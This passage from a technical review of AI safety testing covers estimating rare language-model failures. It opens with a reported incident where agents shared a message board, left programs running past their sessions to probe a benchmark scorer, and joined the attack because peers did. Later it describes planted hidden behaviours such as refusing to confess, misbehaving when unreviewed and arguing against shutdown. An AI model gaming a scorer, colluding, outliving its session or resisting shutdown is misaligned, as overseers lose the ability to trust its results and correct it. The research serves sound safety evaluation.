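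The group could also do things that a lone agent could not. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so no agent could watch the scorer run and then use what it learned. On the message board, agents nearing the end of their runs left small programs that reported on the scorer after those runs ended. One of these programs revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. Other agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own task but could help the rest. METR judges that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached some of the group's milestones alone.

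Other agents' behavior also became a reason to join the attack. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". A test with no peers cannot measure how often that reasoning occurs. A tester could show one agent a message board filled with invented messages and record whether it joins in. This would test how an agent responds to a group, but not whether agents would form a group and build the board themselves.

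Communication can also spread a rare failure from one agent to many. Suppose an agent working alone has a one-in-10,000 chance of discovering a serious exploit. A test of 1,000 separate agents has about a 90% chance of missing it. If 20,000 agents run at once, there is an 86% chance that at least one discovers it. If those agents can communicate, hundreds may then use it. These failures are far from independent, so a run with 1,200 communicating agents is closer to one trial than to 1,200.

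METR's evidence has important limits. Its transcripts came from agents that found the message board, so the 90% figure does not apply to the many agents that never found it. The transcripts were too long to read in full, and METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them, even though copies of that model had taken part. An OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, which might explain part of their behavior. OpenAI had deactivated the main model, so METR could not run the same agents alone and compare the results.

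OpenAI was running a benchmark, not a selection experiment. Nobody scored groups of agents, kept the most dangerous ones and varied them. The incident shows that a group can fail in ways that testing each agent separately would miss, but it doesn't show that selection would have found the failure sooner. To search for such failures, a tester would have to score whole groups. With 50 groups of 1,200 agents, each generation would take 60,000 agent runs, some lasting several days. Smaller groups would need fewer runs, but METR's investigation does not establish how small a group could be and still behave this way.

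## Turning found failures into probabilities

A search's archive of failures doesn't show how often users will encounter them. If a model gets a billion messages a day and one in 1,000 resembles the failing prompts, there could be a million failures a day. If only one in a trillion does, the same archive could mean about one failure every three years.

To estimate a failure rate, the tester also has to know how much more often the search produces each input than users do. Importance sampling and splitting are two established ways to track this. Extreme-value forecasting instead extrapolates from the worst results in a random sample, without using selection.

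### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester picks dangerous inputs more often than users would send them, then gives each failure less weight to compensate. Let p(x) be the probability that a user sends input x, q(x) the probability that the tester picks it, and f(x) its elicitation probability. The failure rate r is the average elicitation probability over the inputs that users send:

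r = Σ p(x) f(x)

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

r = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × f(x)

This is now an average over the inputs that the tester picks. The tester can therefore run k of those inputs and estimate the rate as

r̂ = (1/k) × Σ w(xᵢ) hᵢ, where w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

Here, hᵢ is 1 if run i failed and 0 if it didn't. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over many repetitions of the whole test.

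Suppose a model has only two possible inputs, and it never fails on the first and always fails on the second. Users send the second input 0.1% of the time, so the true failure rate is 0.001. The table shows what happens in 1,000 runs when the tester picks the second input at different rates.

| Share of runs on the failing input | Weight of each failure | Expected failures | Average estimate | Typical error |
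|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (same as users) | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 100% |
| 50% | 0.002 | 500 | 0.001 | 3% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1,000% |

The second row shows the method working well. In the third row, the tester has guessed wrong about which inputs cause failures. There is a 99% chance that the 1,000 runs include no failure, which gives an estimate of zero. In the remaining 1% of cases, the estimate is at least 0.1, a hundred times too high. These errors cancel out on average, but a developer who runs the test once will almost certainly conclude that the model never fails. If the tester never picks the failing input, the estimate is always zero, so the errors no longer cancel out.

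A search that has narrowed onto one weakness creates the same problem. It may sample role-play prompts heavily and misspelled ones rarely. Its estimate will then be stable from run to run, because it measures the role-play failures well, and no one could tell from the numbers that it has missed other failures.

A tester usually can't apply these weights to an archive after an evolutionary search. Calculating them requires q(x), the probability that the search would produce a given prompt, which depends on every earlier round of selection and mutation. The probability that a user would send that exact prompt is usually unknown too. Researchers who use importance sampling on language models therefore choose settings where they can calculate both probabilities.

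*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) credits Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton with formalizing the problem for language models. Wu and Hilton studied small models that always output their most likely next token, and estimated how often a random prompt would produce one particular rare token. They used synthetic distributions of prompts, so each prompt's probability, p(x), was known. One approach, importance sampling, used gradients or a random walk to find prompts that produced the token, then reweighted them. The other, activation extrapolation, fit a distribution to the model's internal scores on ordinary prompts and extended it to values too rare to observe. Importance sampling gave better estimates, and both approaches beat plain random sampling.

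Wu and Hilton also point out that a developer could train a model to reduce its estimated probability of failure. This generalizes adversarial training, in which the model learns from individual failures that someone has found.

### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Randomness in a model's responses to a single query can also cause rare failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how many of these failures a normal test misses. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. They first generated one response per request by choosing the most likely token at each step, then sampled 10,000 responses per request.

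| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one response each | Requests with a harmful response, 10,000 responses each |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge, another language model, graded 10,000 responses per request, so the last column probably includes some of its mistakes. Even so, a single response per request is clearly a poor test of whether a model will ever comply.

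To measure the rate for each request without 10,000 samples, Angell and colleagues sample from an unsafe copy of the model. In this version of importance sampling, the request is fixed and x is the response. The target model assigns a probability p(x) to any response, the copy assigns q(x), and the tester can calculate both exactly. The method has four steps:

1. Record the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, and take the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference to the activations during a response, which researchers call steering, makes the model more likely to comply.
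2. Bring the copy closer to the original, by blending the two models' token probabilities or by switching back to the original after the first few tokens.
3. Choose the strength of the steering, the blend and the switching point on a tenth of the requests.
4. Sample responses from the chosen copy, have the judge label them, and weight each harmful one by p(x)/q(x).

For step 3, the team adapted the cross-entropy method, the selection loop that Uesato and colleagues had ruled out for their robot because falls were too rare. The method is practical here because the steered copies often produce harmful responses.

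The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, the team could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 plain samples would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful response. The method also worked on harmless requests, where the misbehavior was flattering the user (sycophancy) or making up facts. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

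These checks cover only moderately rare failures. The team estimated the reference rates from 10,000 plain samples and left out requests where none of those samples was harmful. The paper lists some estimates as low as five in a trillion, but there was no practical way to confirm them. The judge's mistakes also limit how low an accurate estimate can go. If the judge wrongly flags one response in 10,000, a perfect estimate of how often it reports harm can't fall below about one in 10,000, even for a completely safe model.

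The method needs the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single responses from models that don't reason before answering. They describe how to extend it to conversations by simulating the user but did not test this extension.

They also used the method to measure how much wording matters. Grok-3, a model from xAI, rewrote each of 309 requests 25 times without trying to make them more effective. One request to Llama-3.1-8B, about how to spread hostility toward foreigners, had an estimated harm probability of about one in eight million. The estimate for its most harmful rewrite, which only replaced a few words with synonyms, was 28%. The first estimate is too small to verify, but plain sampling confirmed that the rewrites with the highest estimates quickly produced harmful responses.

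A developer who tests only one wording of a request therefore learns little about how the model will respond to a user who words it differently. The large differences between wordings are also a reason to search across inputs.

### How close the copy has to be

The ideal copy would produce only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the target model produces them. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, so a single sample would give the right answer. Nobody can build this copy directly, because that would require already knowing every harmful response and its probability.

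In PosteriorBench, Xun and colleagues measured how close practical methods come. They compared altered copies with a billion responses from the original model, using 21 tasks that each pair an ordinary user prompt with a behavior.

The benchmark scores a copy on two measures of mismatch, both zero for a perfect match. Forward KL divergence is large when the copy rarely produces responses typical of the real failures. Reverse KL divergence is large when the copy's failures are ones the original model would hardly ever produce. Both are averages of the natural logarithm of a probability ratio, and the benchmark caps forward KL divergence at 50.

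The table shows three copies on one task, which tests for profanity in answers to a question about the phrase "get sandbagged". The original model swears in about one in 18,000 answers.

| How the copy was made | Model runs to build it | Coverage gap | Realism gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on real failures | 3,700,000 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Best of many written system prompts | 19,000 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
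| Steering | 33,000 | 50.0 | 47.3 |

As a rough rule, the number of samples importance sampling needs is e raised to the coverage gap. That is only 22 samples for the fine-tuned copy but about 80 billion for the prompted copy, far more than plain sampling would need. The drawback of the fine-tuned copy is that a tester could estimate the rate to within about 7% without it, by running the original model 3.7 million times and getting about 200 profane answers.

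No method in the benchmark was both faithful and light on compute. Xun and colleagues also confirmed that copies with smaller gaps gave more accurate estimates of the failure rate.

These results differ from Angell's partly because the behaviors differ. The first few words of an answer usually determine whether a model refuses a request, so a tester can steer those words and let the original model write the rest, whereas profanity can appear anywhere in an answer. Switching back to the original model also helped in PosteriorBench, where it reduced both gaps for every kind of copy the team tried it on.

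A mixture of up to 16 system prompts covered more of the real failures than the single best prompt and produced responses that were about as realistic. This is a small but direct example of a population doing better than its best member.

Longer responses and more complicated behaviors made the task harder. The team tested full-length answers in which the model encouraged suicide or claimed to have a physical body, and used a language model to judge them. These behaviors were not especially rare, at about one in 4,500 and one in 1,200 responses, but every method did worse on them than on the main tasks. Even a direct instruction to encourage suicide never produced a copy that did so in at least 10% of its responses, the benchmark's minimum. The task is harder partly because the gaps add up over the length of a response, so the problem could be worse for agents, whose runs include thousands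 of words and dozens of actions.

### Splitting

Splitting works without an unsafe copy. It breaks a rare failure into a series of steps that are each fairly common, and multiplies their probabilities:

1. Run the model 1,000 times on ordinary inputs, and score how close each run came to failing.
2. Keep the top 100 and discard the rest. The score of the worst survivor becomes the first threshold, and about 10% of ordinary runs exceed it.
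3. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again, and vary each copy at random without letting it fall below the threshold.
4. Repeat with higher thresholds until the runs reach the actual failure.

If the survival rates in m rounds are P₁ to Pₘ, the failure rate is

r = P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₘ

This method uses almost the same loop as evolutionary red-teaming, and also records how much each round of selection overstates the frequency of failures. After six rounds that each keep a tenth of the runs, every run in the population may be a failure, but the record shows that such failures occur in only one ordinary run in a million.

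The saving can be enormous. For N independent runs with survival rate P, the squared relative error of one round is (1 − P)/(PN). With P = 0.1 and N = 1,000, that is 0.009. Over six rounds, the errors add up to

6 × 0.009 = 0.054

After 6,000 runs, the squared relative error is about 0.054, so the estimate is typically off by about 23%. For plain sampling, the squared relative error is about 1/(rn), where r is the probability of failure and n is the number of runs. If r is 0.000001, plain sampling needs about 18.5 million runs to reach the same error, some 3,000 times as many.

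The 23% error is the ideal case because it assumes that the 1,000 runs in each round are independent. Many runs are copies of the same survivors and may still resemble each other. If most of the final population descends from a single lucky run in the first round, the true error is much larger.

In splitting, the random changes in step 3 must also keep the varied prompts as common relative to each other as they are in ordinary use. Otherwise, multiplying the survival rates gives the wrong answer. Evolutionary red-teaming doesn't have this restriction, so a language model can rewrite a prompt in whatever way seems most dangerous. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) preserves the relative frequencies with a standard procedure called Metropolis–Hastings. In its simplest form, if a proposed change would make a prompt half as common in ordinary use, the procedure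 accepts it only half the time. It rejects any change that takes the result back below the threshold.

Like other selection loops, splitting needs a graded score, because a yes-or-no judge would almost certainly give every run in the first round a zero. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a differentiable surrogate, which is a smooth score. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) offers a general framework for estimating rare events, but Angell and colleagues note that its experiments measured the readability of a small model's stories, and a graded score for readability is easy to define.

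Even when a score is available, it can be misleading. In Lehman and Stanley's hard maze, robots on the correct route scored worse than robots in dead ends, so a splitting method that used that score would usually discard the robots about to succeed. Most of its estimates of the probability of success would be too low, and an occasional one would be far too high.

### Splitting inside a response

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to responses while the model is still writing them. The target model starts many responses to the same prompt and pauses them at regular checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the method sorts the unfinished responses into bins by how likely they seem to end in a failure, then copies some and drops others so that each occupied bin holds about the same number. The target model writes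 all the text, so the method doesn't have to correct for using an altered copy of the model.

Each response has a weight, and the total weight in a bin stays the same when the number of responses in it changes. Suppose 100 responses start with a weight of 0.01 each. At the first checkpoint, 95 look harmless and five look more likely to fail, so they go into separate bins. The method reduces the harmless bin to 50 responses with a weight of 0.019 each, and copies the five in the other bin until there are 50 with a weight of 0.001 each. If ten of those 50 copies end in failure and none of the harmless-looking responses do, the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.001, or 1%. Without copying, the original five would have produced about one failure.

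The bins resemble the cells of a MAP-Elites grid, since a rare kind of response gets as much attention as a common one. The main addition is the weights, which turn the collection into a probability.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the tester sorts the responses. Sorting affects only how much the estimate varies, and it varies least when the responses in each bin all have about the same chance of failing later. Sorting by a poor signal can therefore lose most of the reduction in variation.

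The method uses the model's internal activations as its signal, because earlier research had found that they can predict the safety of a response soon after it begins. They provide a graded score even when the final verdict is yes or no, but only testers with access to the model's internals can use them. In experiments on several safety tasks, with both small and large models, the method was more efficient and reliable than plain sampling.

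It has a practical advantage over sampling from an unsafe copy. If the developer later changes the definition of a failure, the same weighted responses give an unbiased estimate under the new definition. An unsafe copy built for the old definition may hardly ever produce the new kind of failure.

An earlier method from the same group, Adaptive Multilevel Twisted SMC, trains a sampler on responses with steadily higher classifier scores. Xun and colleagues left it out of PosteriorBench because it can't work from yes-or-no labels.

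### Forecasting from the worst queries seen

Importance sampling and splitting both have to produce a failure to measure it. Jones and colleagues instead forecast failures that a test hasn't produced. They measure the elicitation probability of each query in a random sample, look at how quickly the highest values rise as the sample grows, and extend the trend to more queries.

The forecast uses a score that spreads out very small probabilities. For a query with elicitation probability p, the score is

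ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a more dangerous query. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximum values, shows that the maximum of a large sample tends to follow one of three types of distribution under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume that it follows the Gumbel type, which has a location μ and a scale β. The share of queries with a score above ψ is then

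S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β))

For high scores, the inner exponential is very small. Since 1 − e^(−ε) is close to ε when ε is small,

S(ψ) ≈ e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)

Taking logarithms gives a straight line:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, where a = −1/β and b = μ/β

Among n queries, the most dangerous should have a score near the level that only one query in n exceeds. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n gives −ln n = aψ + b, and therefore

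ψ = −(ln n + b)/a = μ + β ln n

(The paper has ln n − b in this last step, which appears to be a misprint because it doesn't follow from the line before.) The highest score therefore rises by the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold, which means −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time.

For example, suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. Written as powers of ten, these probabilities have exponents of −6 and −4, so the exponent shrinks in magnitude by a third with every tenfold increase in queries.

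| Number of queries | Forecast for the most dangerous query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

A test of 1,000 queries with one response each would probably have found no failures here, yet the forecast predicts that at least one query will produce a failure more than once in 20 tries. The forecast is also fragile. If the second measured value had been 0.003% instead of 0.01%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 0.3% instead of 1.7%. Jones and colleagues fit their line to the ten highest scores, which is more stable than fitting it to two points but still depends heavily on which queries are in the sample.

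### How accurate the forecasts were

In the tests on dangerous chemical and biological substances, 86% of forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true highest elicitation probability. The share was 72% across all test sizes in the main experiment, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large.

For safety, a forecast that is too low is worse than one that is too high. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Ordinary queries dominate that fit, and their spread contains little information about the extremes.

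Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which a tester can calculate without sampling. A model could give the same information in many other words, so this probability understates the danger. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled at least 100 responses per query and counted those that contained a key term. In some cases, no query in the test produced a key term more than half the time, but at least one in the larger set would. The forecasts correctly predicted this in 75% of those cases.

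The method also worked on failures that nobody was trying to cause. The team wrote about 100,000 system prompts for ordinary jobs, such as a sales assistant, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When no system prompt in the test raised the probability of the undesirable answer above 50%, the forecast of its highest probability was off by an average of 14 percentage points. However, multiple-choice answers are weak evidence of what an agent would do.

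Forecasts can also help a tester decide whether to spend the remaining budget on a cheap attack-writing model or an expensive one. They identified the better attacker in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was better more often. When the two attackers' best results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

Angell and colleagues' estimates could replace the exact harmful sentence, since they cover any response the judge labels harmful. They tried a related forecast on their 7,725 rewritten requests, using 30% of them to predict the highest risks among the rest, and the predictions agreed well with the results. But they split the requests at random, so most of those in the larger group had close paraphrases in the smaller one, and the experiment did not test unfamiliar kinds of requests.

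### What a forecast assumes

Jones and colleagues assume that users will send the same kinds of queries that the developer tested, only more of them. This assumption fails when attackers adapt to the model or ordinary users find new uses for it. The team suggests sampling queries from past traffic or a small trial release, and updating the forecast while the model is in use.

The sample also has to be random. If a tester fits the line to prompts from an evolutionary search, the ten highest scores are not the top ten from a known number of ordinary queries, so n has no meaning. Testers therefore need separate sets of inputs for the search and the forecast.

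Even a random sample can't reveal a sudden jump in elicitation probability. Suppose a model fails every time on one input in a million and never on the rest. A test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly measure an elicitation probability of zero for all of them, which leaves no trend to extend. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many queries as they had measured. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion uses means extrapolating by a factor of a million. This works only if no new kind of failure appears among the additional queries, and checking that requires other methods.

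Such a failure appeared in Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises. A forecast based on the properly isolated ones would have put its probability at zero.

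## What coverage figures show

A high coverage figure means that a search has filled most of the cells in its archive. Wang and colleagues, for example, filled 96% to 98% of their 154 cells, leaving three to six empty. This doesn't show that only 2% to 4% of the target model's failures remain to be found.

Refused prompts count toward coverage too. Before any search began, public collections of harmful requests filled 12% of the grid for Gemma-2-9B, although the average toxicity in those cells was only about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Coverage is also uninformative when it is close to 100%. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of attackers from four to eight, the QD-score rose from 93.9 to 99.6, but coverage stayed at 98%.

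### A full grid with a missing cell

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran. The risk categories in Wang and colleagues' grid include violent crimes, privacy and defamation, but none covers this behavior.

The search assigns every prompt to the category the judge rates most likely, so a prompt that triggers the false claim still gets a cell. Its toxicity score is close to zero, and a more toxic prompt soon replaces it. The grid could therefore fill up while the failure occurs hundreds of times without anyone noticing.

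Coverage also depends on the size of the cells. For example, an archive might hold 95 prompts in a grid of ten topics and ten styles. The table shows how its coverage changes if the tester merges the styles into pairs, or splits each cell into one for short prompts and one for long prompts. The prompts stay the same, and no merged cell combines two empty ones.

| Grid | Cells | Filled cells | Coverage |
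|---|---|---|---|
| 10 topics, 5 broad styles | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 10 topics, 10 styles | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| 10 topics, 10 styles, 2 lengths | 200 | 95 | 48% |

The tester could raise the last figure back to 95% by padding the short prompts with irrelevant text and trimming the long ones. That would fill 95 more cells without revealing any new weakness. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other sets of styles could change the size of the cells and the QD-score, and they leave that test to future work.

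### Judge errors and near-duplicates

A stricter rule would count a cell as filled only if the judge rated a response harmful. This excludes refusals, but the judge's mistakes can still fill cells. When Mitra checked 50 responses by hand, most of the judge's errors were missed failures, and it never mistook a refusal for compliance. By the rule of three, zero such errors in 50 responses is consistent with an error rate of up to about 6%. At that rate, if errors are independent, a search that tries 50 candidates per cell has a 95% chance of at least one false success in each cell (1 − 0.94⁵⁰), so it would report about 95% coverage on a model that never fails.

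The actual error rate may be far lower, but false successes do get into archives. In Rainbow Teaming's cyberattack search, human experts rejected 6% to 20% of the recorded successes.

Near-duplicates can inflate a count of failures even if every failure is real. Shelar and Desell sorted the same 3,139 prompts into species using four combinations of distance measure and grouping rule, and the results differed greatly. All four used the same distance threshold, although one of the chain versions required more neighbors to form a group.

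| Distance | Grouping rule | Species | Prompts in no species | Largest species' share of grouped prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Leader | 356 | 30% | 6% |
| Embedding | Chain | 167 | 25% | 14% |
| Implication | Leader | 463 | 50% | 2% |
| Implication | Chain | 10 | 39% | 96% |

A tester could therefore describe this collection as 463 kinds of prompt or as ten. For a developer, two attacks are the same kind if one fix stops both, and neither distance measures whether one fix would.

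### Estimating what is still unseen

Ecologists have a similar problem when they catch some of the insects in a forest and want to know how many species they missed. One of their tools, the Good-Turing estimator, uses the number of species they caught only once.

Suppose a tester collects 1,000 failures by independent random sampling and sorts them into kinds. Forty kinds appear exactly once. If f₁ is the number of kinds seen once and n is the number of failures, the estimated chance that the next failure is of a new kind is

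f₁/n = 40/1,000 = 4%

To see why, imagine that each of the 1,000 failures in turn had arrived last. It would have been a discovery only if the other 999 included none of its kind, which is true of 40 of them. The same argument works in symbols. If kind i makes up a share pᵢ of all failures, the expected number of kinds seen once is

E[f₁] = Σ n pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

Dividing by n gives Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which equals the chance that the last failure is of a kind not seen among the first n − 1.

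The 4% is a share of future failures, not a share of kinds. A related estimator called Chao1 also uses f₂, the number of kinds seen twice, and for large samples puts the number of unseen kinds at about

f₁² / (2f₂)

If the tester has found 100 kinds of failure, 40 of them once and 20 of them twice, the estimated number of unseen kinds is 40²/(2 × 20) = 40. The sample would then contain only 71% of all kinds (100 of 140), even though 96% of future failures will be of kinds already found.

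A 4% chance can still matter a great deal when the model is widely used. If the model fails once in 10,000 uses, a billion uses will produce 100,000 failures, including about 4,000 of kinds the tester has never seen. The estimate does not show how severe those 4,000 will be.

### Why selection breaks the estimate

The Good-Turing argument works because any of the failures could equally well have come last. In an evolutionary search, later candidates descend from earlier ones, so the order matters.

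Suppose a search finds 1,000 varied failures, including 40 kinds seen only once, and then produces 9,000 variations of one role-play prompt. The estimate falls from 4% to 0.4%, although the variations provide no new information about the model's other weaknesses. The chance of a discovery can also rise suddenly. If a mutation produces a stepping stone, its descendants may reach kinds of failure that the search had almost no chance of finding before.

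A finished MAP-Elites archive can't be used for this calculation because it keeps only one prompt per cell. If each cell counts as a kind, every kind appears exactly once and the estimate is always 100%. The tester would need a log of every candidate the search tried, and even then the candidates would not be independent.

### How software fuzzing met the same problem

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. AFL, a popular fuzzer, is an evolutionary search. It makes random changes to existing input files and keeps a new file if it reaches code that no earlier file reached. Like red-teamers, its users have to work out what a long search that finds nothing proves.

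In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) treated each input as an animal in a survey and each path through the program as a species. The main example was a run of AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
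| Estimated share of paths found | 78% | 98% |

AFL had found no crashes. Böhme counted any crash as a new path, so the estimated chance that the next input finds a new path is also an upper limit on the chance that it causes a crash. A coverage figure alone does not provide this limit.

A percentage of an estimated total, like a percentage of a grid, can change a lot with little new discovery. AFL's coverage rose from 78% to 98% in the second 12 hours, but it found only about 150 new paths in that time, on top of 4,944. Most of the rise came from a fall in the estimated total, from about 6,400 paths to about 5,200. After a week, the estimate was 5,408, so AFL had probably found about 91% of the paths by hour 12.

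Böhme's estimates also apply only to inputs that AFL could produce by mutating its starting files. Similarly, a red-teaming search that never changes an agent's network connection could have a near-zero estimated chance of finding new failures and still be unable to reach the failure in Anthropic's exercises. Fuzzing has one advantage over red-teaming here, which is that the paths through a program exist whether or not the tester thinks of them, while someone has to invent a list of attack styles.

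### Adaptive bias

Because AFL keeps the files that reach new code, its chance of finding a given path changes during the run. Fuzzing researchers call the resulting error adaptive bias. Ten minutes into a run, AFL had executed 70.5% of libjpeg-turbo's statements. Böhme's method forecast 71.7% at 15 minutes, but coverage jumped to 83.3%. Most of the other forecasts were within one percentage point of the actual figure.

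*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) reports that estimators designed for random testing substantially underestimate the remaining risk when applied to greybox fuzzers like AFL. An engineer who stops when the estimated risk reaches an acceptable level might need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk is that low. The paper also introduces estimators that account for this bias.

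Other researchers have proposed waiting until the number of paths seen once has fallen to the number seen twice, by which time AFL's feedback should no longer make much difference. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test this but has no results yet. The researchers will compare fuzzers with and without feedback, and also use artificial programs whose true amount of reachable code is known.

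The estimate can also be too high, because one input can reach many new pieces of code. In an example from *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), the hundredth input enters a rarely used part of a program, and the number of code blocks reached by only one input jumps from 4 to 1,021. Good-Turing then gives 1,021/100, or 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. The paper's alternative counts the inputs that reach at least one such block. Three of the 100 do, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, testers who relied on Good-Turing to decide when to stop would have wasted about seven times as much testing time as those who used the new method.

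The same problem would affect tests of AI agents, since one long run can include many unfamiliar actions. But counting whole runs suggests a way around the lack of independence. A tester could run the same evolutionary search 50 times with different random seeds, which would make the searches independent of each other even though the candidates within each one are not. If ten of the searches each found a kind of failure that no other search found, another search would have about a 10/50, or 20%, chance of finding a new kind. This fits Kaur's rule of counting a whole adaptive campaign as one trial. However, it takes 50 times the compute, and the result still covers only failures that this search can reach.

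### The rising cost of new discoveries

More searching also brings diminishing returns. In *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020), a study of almost 300 programs that used over four years of processor time, twice as many machines found the same bugs in half the time. But the number of machines needed to find more bugs in the same time grew exponentially with the number of additional bugs. Each additional bug in a 24-hour run might require doubling the number of machines, so ten more might require 1,024 times as many.

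One explanation is that some bugs are far rarer than others. Suppose one bug occurs once in 1,000 inputs, another once in 2,000, another once in 4,000, and so on. Each time the number of inputs doubles, testing then finds roughly one more bug.

Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by rescaling the times in their records, and assumed that the machines could share discoveries instantly, so a real search would need more computing power. Nobody has established that language models follow the same law, but if they do, a flat discovery curve is weak evidence that a search is complete. In the simple example, a search that finds a bug after 16,000 inputs can be expected to need about 16,000 more to find the next one. A tester who stopped halfway to the next bug would see a long run without discoveries, even though rarer bugs remained.

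### Planting known failures

A more direct test is to plant failures in a model and count how many each search finds. The tester then knows the true total and doesn't have to estimate it.

The largest test of this kind is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and the team trained it not to confess. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The team did 16 runs per model with each of 13 sets of tools.

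| Tools added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied text completions | 58.0% |
| Many varied samples of the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings for the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Records of conversations by another auditing agent, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful setups, a second model wrote a varied batch of inputs, ran the target on all of them and returned every result to the investigator. When the investigator used the same techniques without the second model, its success rate was no better than with ordinary chat. Variety therefore helped, but these tools did not keep the best inputs and mutate them, so the result is not evidence that selection helps.

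The most effective tool also depended on the behavior. With ordinary chat, the investigator identified excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but excessive deference to users in only 17. With Petri's records, it identified the animal welfare concern in 37 runs and the deference in 41. A tester who compared only the overall rates would have discarded Petri, although it was much better for finding excessive deference.

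Recovery rates depend heavily on how the developer plants the behavior. Half the models learned it from documents that described it, and the best tool succeeded in about 85% of runs on these models. The other half learned it from example conversations, and the tool's success rate on them was only about 31%, inferred from the overall average. Many of the behaviors also appear often in the right setting, so even a high score would be weak evidence of how well the tool finds failures that occur once in a million uses.

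Kane and colleagues planted failures that were harder to trigger. Their five models misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the response. The models would then, for example, leave out warnings about clear dangers or argue against being shut down. The team tried ten prompt attacks and collected 100 responses to each attack from every model. The hidden behavior appeared about as often in control models as in the models that had it.

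The team then fine-tuned a small share of each model's parameters on obvious examples of the behavior. In all five pairs, the model that already had the behavior learned to show it everywhere faster than its control did. The method doesn't require finding the triggering situation, but someone still has to guess the behavior. Kane and colleagues did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit. The ten attacks were also fixed in advance, so their failure doesn't show that an adaptive search would have missed the trigger.

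They do report one result from an evolutionary search, which another team ran on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It found prompts that made the model falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at a user or recommend hard drugs. Fine-tuning 5% of the adjustable parameters gave a matching result, reaching 64% of the full fine-tuning score for false claims about code and 0% for the other two behaviors. This agreement makes the search's two null results more credible, but nobody had planted these behaviors, so the correct answers are unknown.

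### The missing comparison

Neither these two studies nor the red-teaming studies described earlier compare population search with gradient search at equal budgets on rare planted failures, so the evidence doesn't show which method would find more of them.

A suitable test would plant failures with known, very low rates and give each method the same compute. The people who choose the descriptors and target responses must not know which failures were planted. The test would also need models with nothing planted, to measure false alarms.

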